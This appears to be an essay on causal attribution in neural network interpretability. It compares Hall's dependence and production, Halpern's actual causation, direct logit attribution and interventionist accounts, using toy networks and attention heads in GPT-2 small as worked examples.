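The number of subsets doubles with each added component. Aghilar and colleagues needed about 21 minutes on one CPU for their ten heads. At the same speed, 20 heads would take about 15 days and 26 heads about two and a half years. Sampling random orders makes Shapley values feasible to estimate, since one order of all 144 heads takes 144 runs and a thousand orders take 144,000. But a sample can miss the one context in which a component is useless, which makes the component's uniqueness look too high, as Aghilar and colleagues point out.

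Finding actual causes in Halpern's sense is harder still. Each variable can belong to the candidate cause, be held at its actual value, or be left free to respond, which gives about 3ⁿ combinations for n variables. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 5 × 10⁶⁸. Reyd and colleagues note that deciding whether a candidate is an actual cause is NP-complete. Checking a proposed set of variables to hold fixed takes only one run of the model, but every known method that always finds the right set takes exponential time in the worst case.

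Recent algorithms avoid some of this work. Reyd and colleagues use a beam search, which starts from small sets of changes and extends only the few that come closest to cancelling the effect. It runs in polynomial time but can miss causes. The user has to supply the measure of closeness, and for a language model the logit margin would be a natural choice. They tested the search on a Boolean system of adjustable size, on variants of that system with randomness or more than two values per variable, and on small random models.

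*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents an exact search for the minimal causes of a network's prediction. The variables are the network's input features, such as a loan applicant's income, not its internal components. The algorithm calculates bounds on the network's output for a whole group of combinations at once, discards the group if the prediction cannot change anywhere in it, and otherwise splits the group and tries again. Within 180 seconds, it found every minimal cause in models of up to 28 variables, which have about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations, and it finished on two thirds of the instances with 30 variables. More than one minimal cause existed in 68.7% of the instances, so an algorithm that stops at the first one would often give an incomplete answer.

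Halpern's definition requires some set of variables that reveals the dependence when held fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues instead score how much dependence appears on average over randomly drawn sets. The score is graded and can be estimated by sampling. They prove that, under certain conditions, it is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause, and it agreed with the accepted verdicts in ten checks that included overdetermination and preemption. In Alice's case, it ranks her gender above her credit, but only if the method holds some variables fixed. Otherwise it makes the same mistake as SHAP. If only a few rare sets reveal the dependence, sampling can take as much computation as trying every set.

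These three studies don't search for causes among a language model's attention heads, where the order of the layers would make the search much smaller. To find out whether the name movers of GPT-2 small caused the answer, a researcher has to choose which other heads to hold at their intact outputs. Only the 23 other heads in layers 10 and 11 can respond to the name movers, so there are 2²³, or about 8.4 million, choices instead of 2¹⁴¹. Checking them all at the speed of Aghilar and colleagues' CPU would take about four months. A researcher with faster hardware could probably do the exact search for this one set of heads, if the MLP layers are left free to change.

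## Dependence and production as accounts of what a component causes

Ablating the name movers of GPT-2 small barely changes the model's answer if later heads are free to respond, and changes it much more if those heads are frozen. The two results are compatible, and Hall's 2004 distinction between dependence and production means we don't have to choose between them to say whether the name movers caused the answer. An effect depends on a cause that makes a difference to it, and is produced by a cause that helps to bring it about. Most causes do both, so the distinction is easy to overlook.

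His argument starts from five principles, each of which seems true of causes:

- Dependence: if e would not have happened without a separate event c, then c is a cause of e.
- Omissions: the failure of something to happen can be a cause or an effect.
- Transitivity: a cause of a cause of e is itself a cause of e.
- Locality: an unbroken sequence of intermediate causes, continuous in space and time, connects a cause to its effect.
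- Intrinsicness: the events that make up a process, together with the laws of nature, determine whether it is causal, whatever its surroundings.

Philosophers have used the last three principles to repair the simple test of dependence. David Lewis's causal chains assume Transitivity, for example, and his quasi-dependence assumes something like Intrinsicness. Hall gives examples in which each of the three conflicts with Dependence and with Omissions. He concludes that all five principles are true, but of different relations. Dependence and Omissions describe the relation he calls dependence, and the other three describe production. He compares this to the word "mother", which can mean the woman who supplied a child's DNA, the one who carried the child or the one who raised it.

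### The bomber and its escort

Preemption gives production without dependence. Suzy's throw produces the shattering, although Billy would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. Hall gives an example of dependence without production, in which Suzy flies a bomber towards a target with Billy as her escort. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot down Suzy, and she bombs the target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but the shot doesn't produce it, because the fight takes place hundreds of miles from Suzy and has no effect on her plane. This is double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing.

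An invented network can have the same structure:

- Head A adds 3 to the logit margin.
- Neuron N reads two earlier components, T (the threat) and E (the escort). Its activation is max(0, T − E), and it subtracts 5 from the margin for each unit of activation.

On the prompt of interest, T and E are both 1. Zero ablation gives these results:

| Ablated | Activation of N | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 3 |
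| A | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | −2 |
| T | 0 | 3 |
| T and E | 0 | 3 |

Component E does nothing except inhibit an inhibitor. Its total effect is 5, larger than A's, but the whole margin comes from A.

The example violates Locality because N is inactive, so no active component connects E to the output. It also violates Intrinsicness. On another prompt, A and E might have the same activations while T is 0. Ablating E would then change nothing, so T, which adds nothing to the answer, partly determines whether the margin depends on E. Similarly, in Hall's story, the same shot would have made no difference to the bombing if the enemy's base had been about to call the pilot home.

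The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work partly like E. They steer the name movers away from copying "John", which would lower the margin. The name movers are closer to Suzy's throw, since they write most of the margin, yet it hardly depends on them.

People disagree about whether Billy's shot caused the bombing, but nobody hesitates to call a producer a cause, so Hall thinks production is in some sense the more central notion. Skow (2023) replies in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention* that the best-known arguments against counting double prevention as causation apply to only one kind of it, which he calls blocking.

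### An escort with a backup

Redundancy can also remove the dependence in double prevention. Hall adds a second escort who would have shot down the enemy if Billy had missed. The bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, and his shot still doesn't produce it, but many people would give him some credit for it.

Suppose the network has a second escort that is inactive while E is active and suppresses N if E is ablated. E's direct and total effects are then both 0. Hall considers Stephen Yablo's suggestion to hold fixed the fact that the second escort did not fire. With the second escort frozen at 0, ablating E lowers the margin to −2, so E counts as a cause.

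He then replaces the second escort with a shield that makes the bomber invulnerable. Giving Billy any credit is now something of a strain, and Hall finds it unclear what one could hold fixed. In a network, it is too easy to find something to hold fixed. If the shield is a later neuron that adds back whatever N subtracts, it is silent in the intact network, and freezing it at 0 while ablating E again lowers the margin to −2. E therefore gets credit under the same test in both cases, although people judge the two stories differently. Hall left this problem unsolved.

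### The boulder, and chains that break

Mueller applies Hall's story of a hiker who ducks a rolling boulder, reported by Hitchcock (2001), to neural networks. The hiker's survival depends on his ducking, and his ducking depends on the boulder, but his survival does not depend on the boulder, because without it he would have walked on safely. Dependence is therefore not transitive. On Hall's view, the story is not a counterexample to the transitivity of production, because ducking only prevents a collision that would have prevented his survival, so no chain of production runs from the boulder to his survival.

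The invented network has the structure of the boulder case if an earlier component R activates both T and E. The margin depends on E, and E depends on R, but ablating R turns off both T and E, which leaves the margin at 3. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small may provide a real example. If the model would have completed "All's fair in love and" with "love" without this head, then the answer "war" depends on the head's suppression of "love", and the suppression depends on earlier components that favoured "love". But without those components there would have been nothing to suppress.

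Mueller expects dependence in networks to be intransitive as a rule. He cites two conditions from Halpern that together guarantee that if Z depends on Y and Y depends on X, then Z depends on X:

- For every value that Y can take, some value of X gives Y that value.
- Every path from X to Z passes through Y.

He thinks neither condition is likely to hold for individual neurons. Many neurons influence Y at once, so X can rarely set Y's value by itself. Suppose X raises Y from 2 to 3, and Z is active whenever Y is above 1. Y depends on X, and Z depends on Y, since setting Y to 0 turns Z off. But ablating X only lowers Y to 2, which leaves Z on, so Z doesn't depend on X even though X has no opposing route to Z. The other condition is unlikely to hold because most of a layer's neurons offer a path from X to Z that bypasses Y, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers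 between X and Z.

Everything passes through the residual stream at the end of a layer, but the whole stream is too coarse a unit to explain much. Mueller therefore recommends reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about the two components it joins, not about components further along.

Mueller also shows that researchers can miss the steps that build a signal if they keep only components that affect the output. An earlier study of Pythia 70M had found a unit that promotes the next item in a list, such as "4" after "1, 2, 3", but in that study's circuit nothing led into this unit. He searched for earlier units that change its activation. Some respond to particular numbers, later ones to lists of numbers, and others to increasing lists. These local links explain how the network builds the signal, but some links can work by suppressing an inhibitor rather than by production, so a path of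 arrows does not by itself establish production.

### What a component adds towards the answer

If production is a separate relation, something in the network should correspond to it. The simplest candidate is the amount a component writes in the direction that favours the answer, which researchers call direct logit attribution. This score equals the component's direct effect when its output is replaced with zero. The scores of all the components and the starting vector add up to the margin, apart from any fixed offset.

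The score does not depend on what would have happened otherwise, which is right for a measure of production. It assigns nearly all of the margin to the three name movers. In the invented network, A scores 3 and E scores 0. A silent backup also scores 0. The score is wrong in three other situations.

The first is later erasure. Suppose an early head writes 2 in favour of the answer, a neuron in the middle layers removes it, and a late head then writes another 2. Their scores are 2, −2 and 2, which sum to a margin of 2. The remaining 2 comes from the late head, but the early head has the same score because the sum doesn't depend on the order in which they wrote.

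The score also misses what a component contributes through later components. An early head that supplies the information a later head copies scores 0, the same as E, although the early head helps to produce the answer and E does not. Researchers can partly correct this by working backwards. If the attention weights and rescaling steps are held fixed, a head's output is a weighted sum of what it reads, so its score divides exactly among earlier components. The division fails for attention weights and MLP neurons because they are nonlinear. When unit B needs both inputs, each helps to turn it on, but the arithmetic does not determine how much of its output came from each.

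Zero is also a questionable baseline. A head that writes 1 in favour of "Mary" on every prompt, whatever names the prompt contains, scores 1 by direct attribution but 0 relative to its own average. A neuron that usually opposes the answer but is inactive on this prompt scores 0 by direct attribution and more than 0 relative to its average.

### Something conserved

Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe analysed causation as a physical process in which objects exchange a conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum. This works for the bottle, since Suzy's stone passes momentum to it and Billy's does not. *The metaphysics of causal models* gives two standard objections to simple versions of this theory. First, physical processes are everywhere, and light also travels from Billy's throw to the bottle. Second, these theories have difficulty with prevention and absence, as when a driver's failure to brake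 causes an accident. Other theories, such as regularity theories, have less trouble here. Dowe notes that on a regularity theory, not throwing rocks can count as a cause of windows not breaking, because one regularly goes with the other.

Mueller finds the idea appealing but asks what the conserved quantity in a transformer could be. In recurrent networks, he suggests, it might be related to the state passed from one time step to the next. The closest thing in a transformer is the residual stream, where a vector written by one component stays in the sum and a later component can cancel it only by adding its opposite.

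However, reading the stream takes nothing out of it. When a name mover copies "Mary" to the last word of the prompt, the earlier position keeps its copy, and any number of heads can read the same vector. The amount of "Mary" in the network therefore grows. Attention is conserved in the sense that each head's weights sum to 1, but a head divides this total among positions in the text and does not pass it to another component.

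The computer obeys conservation of energy, but its energy flow does not help to pick out causes either. A chip carries out much the same multiplications for a head that a researcher has zeroed as for an active one.

### Following the information

The remaining candidate is a traceable flow of information. On this view, a component helps produce the answer if it carries information about the answer that later components read and pass on to the output. This view includes early heads that direct logit attribution misses, such as the induction heads that detect a repeated name.

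A component can carry information that nothing uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability (2025)* tested this with BERT, a language model, using random weights. A simple classifier trained on its activations for 300 film reviews could still predict better than chance whether a review was positive. The network had learned nothing about reviews, so finding information in an activation does not show that the network relies on it. Tracing which components resemble what a later one computes has a similar weakness. Mueller warns that a method of this kind by Ferrando and Voita need not find the real causes.

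Information about a token also doesn't determine whether a component raises or lowers that token's score. Head 10.7 attends to "Mary" much as the name movers do, but it uses that information to lower the score of "Mary".

A silent neuron can also carry information. Suppose T is always active and E is active on half of all prompts. Neuron N is then silent exactly when E is active, so N's state carries the full one bit of information about E's state. That bit passes from E through N to the margin, even though N writes nothing when E is active. A theory based on information flow would therefore treat the escort as a producer.

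The table compares these measures with the verdicts that Hall's examples suggest. It omits conserved quantities, since no suitable quantity is available.

| Component | Margin depends on it? | Direct logit attribution | Information reaches the output? | Producer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head with a perfect backup | no | positive | yes | yes |
| Early head that a later head reads | yes | 0 | yes | yes |
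| Escort E | yes | 0 | yes | no |
| Head whose output a later neuron erases | no | positive | no | no |
| Head that writes against the answer | yes | negative | yes | no |

Information flow and dependence both wrongly count the escort and the opposing head as causes, and dependence also misses the head with a backup. Direct logit attribution gets those three cases right but is wrong about the early head and the erased head.

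### The same network written two ways

A deeper objection to production in networks is that excitation and inhibition involve the same arithmetic. Suppose that, on the prompts where T is 1, a neuron H that copies E replaces neuron N. A fixed offset subtracts 5 from the margin, and H adds 5 when active.

| | Bomber network | Rewritten network |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 5 + 5 = 3 |
| E ablated | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 − 5 + 0 = −2 |
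| A ablated | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 5 + 5 = 0 |

Every ablation of A or E gives the same margin in both networks. In the bomber network, E silences a neuron that would have opposed the answer. In the rewritten network, E activates a neuron that supports it. By Hall's standard, E is a producer only in the rewritten network, although the two networks differ only in where the constant goes. Similarly, two negative weights in a row have the same positive product as two positive weights of the same sizes.

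Attention works the same way. Suppose a head can attend only to "Mary" and "John", and their attention scores are equal, so each gets half. Raising the score of "Mary" by 2 gives "Mary" 88% of the attention, and lowering the score of "John" by 2 has the same effect. Whether an S-inhibition head prevents the copying of "John" or promotes the copying of "Mary" then depends only on how we describe it.

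One could reply that the two networks have different activations, and that zero is special for some neurons. A neuron that computes max(0, x) adds nothing when x is negative, and small changes to x make no difference. But an attention head's output is almost never exactly zero, and zero loses its special status when researchers compare activations with their averages. If E is active on half the prompts, N contributes −2.5 on average and 0 on this prompt, while H contributes 2.5 on average and 5 on this prompt. Both are 2.5 above their averages, so the two networks agree on this measure, but only because N's inactivity now counts as a contribution.

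Hall's own analysis of production relies on the same choice. Roughly, a set of events at one time is sufficient for e if e would still occur had nothing else happened at that time. The producers are the members of the smallest sufficient set, provided that tracing the process step by step gives the same result. If backups prevent this, one looks for a matching process where the backups are absent. In the bomber network, A alone is sufficient for a positive margin, because T is also absent when nothing else happens. In the rewritten network, A alone leaves the margin at −2, so the smallest sufficient set contains E.

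The analysis needs a state in which nothing happens, and Hall assumes that such a state would never change. This assumption fails in a network with fixed offsets, because a neuron with a positive offset becomes active even when all its inputs are zero.

Hall noticed a version of the problem. He describes a box that fires only when it receives signals from both c and d. Inside the box, d's signal silences a neuron that would have blocked c's signal. So d is a producer if we describe the box as a unit, but a double preventer if we describe its parts. He thinks either answer can be right, depending on the level of description. Interpretability researchers choose a level of description whenever they treat an attention head as one component or divide it into the scores, weights and vectors it computes.

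### Doing without production

James Woodward's interventionist account avoids the objection because it defines causes by what happens when someone changes a variable. E is a total cause of the margin in both networks. A head with a perfect backup is a contributing cause, since its effect appears when the backup is frozen. Freezing N at 0 in one network corresponds to freezing H at 1 in the other, so rewriting the equations does not change these classifications.

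This account does not distinguish the escort from an early head that supplies information, because both are total causes that act entirely through later components. This limitation seems acceptable for networks, where the difference between the two easily disappears. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that none of the main accounts fully reduces causation to something else, but that some supply useful concepts, including total, contributing and actual cause.

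### Keeping only what happened

Other philosophers combine dependence and production. Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, describe a situation with a set of causal laws, which may involve chance, and a record of what actually happened. To judge whether c caused e, they first adjust the laws to fit the record, for example by removing some. They count c as a cause if, under the adjusted laws, preventing c gives e some chance of not happening.

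Whether a component counts as a cause depends on which rules we remove before ablating it. Suppose we remove every rule that did not operate on this prompt. For a head with a silent backup, this removes the rule that activates the backup, so ablating the head destroys the answer and the head is a cause. In the bomber network, it removes the rule by which N opposes the answer, so ablating E changes nothing and E is not a cause. If we keep every rule, the head is not a cause and E is. *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic (2014)* leaves this choice open, so that one definition covers plain dependence, Hall's proposals and others.

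This shows that production and dependence can be the same test applied to different sets of rules. The arithmetic objection still applies, however, because the rule that operated in the rewritten network is the one by which E activates H. That rule therefore stays, and E becomes a cause again.

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that the purpose of statements about causes is to help people communicate and learn a causal model efficiently. He therefore defines causation as dependence in some structural simplification of the model. A circuit is roughly this kind of simplification of a network, and the name movers are causes in a circuit that leaves out their backups. Which components count as causes then depends largely on what a simplification may leave out.

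### Letting the question decide

A pluralist accepts several causal relations and chooses between them according to the purpose. Hitchcock's *Of Humean Bondage* (2003) argues that philosophers should try to capture the many ways events are bound together rather than a single causal relation. Strevens's *Causal Reality* proposes a compromise, with one underlying causal reality and two levels at which people talk about it.

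Hall argues that decisions should be based on dependence. Suppose all you want is for your team to win, and it certainly will if you stay on the sidelines. If you play, it will probably lose, but if it wins you will have helped to produce the win. You should not play. Engineers deciding whether to delete a component should also look at dependence. Deleting the three name movers lowers the margin by 0.28, so their direct effect of 2.52 would mislead engineers about what the deletion does.

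An explanation may need to cite production or dependence, depending on the question. If someone asks what led up to a window breaking, the answer is that Suzy threw a stone. If they ask why it broke even though Billy was running to stop her, the answer is that Billy tripped. In the name task, a researcher would point to the name movers if asked what produced "Mary", and to the S-inhibition heads if asked why the model output "Mary" even though the prompt mentions "John" twice.

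*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* builds this idea into a general framework, in which an explanation of a network is a simpler model that answers a chosen set of causal questions. The paper treats overdetermination as a major reason why incompatible explanations can fit equally well, and recommends asking richer questions through more targeted interventions. For example, in a toy network from the post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, several subcircuits scored perfectly when the question was whether each could preserve the behaviour or whether changing it would destroy the behaviour. One stood out only when the questions were about the rest of the network.

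Pluralism still leaves some questions without an exact answer. At the end of a transformer, a researcher can calculate exactly how much each component wrote towards the answer, because the margin is a sum and everyone can agree on the scale. But if a neuron needs both of its inputs to activate, there is no exact answer to how much of the activation each input produced. There may also be no exact answer to whether a head excited or inhibited. In these cases, a researcher can report what each intervention does and which values it holds fixed, without deciding which input was the producer.
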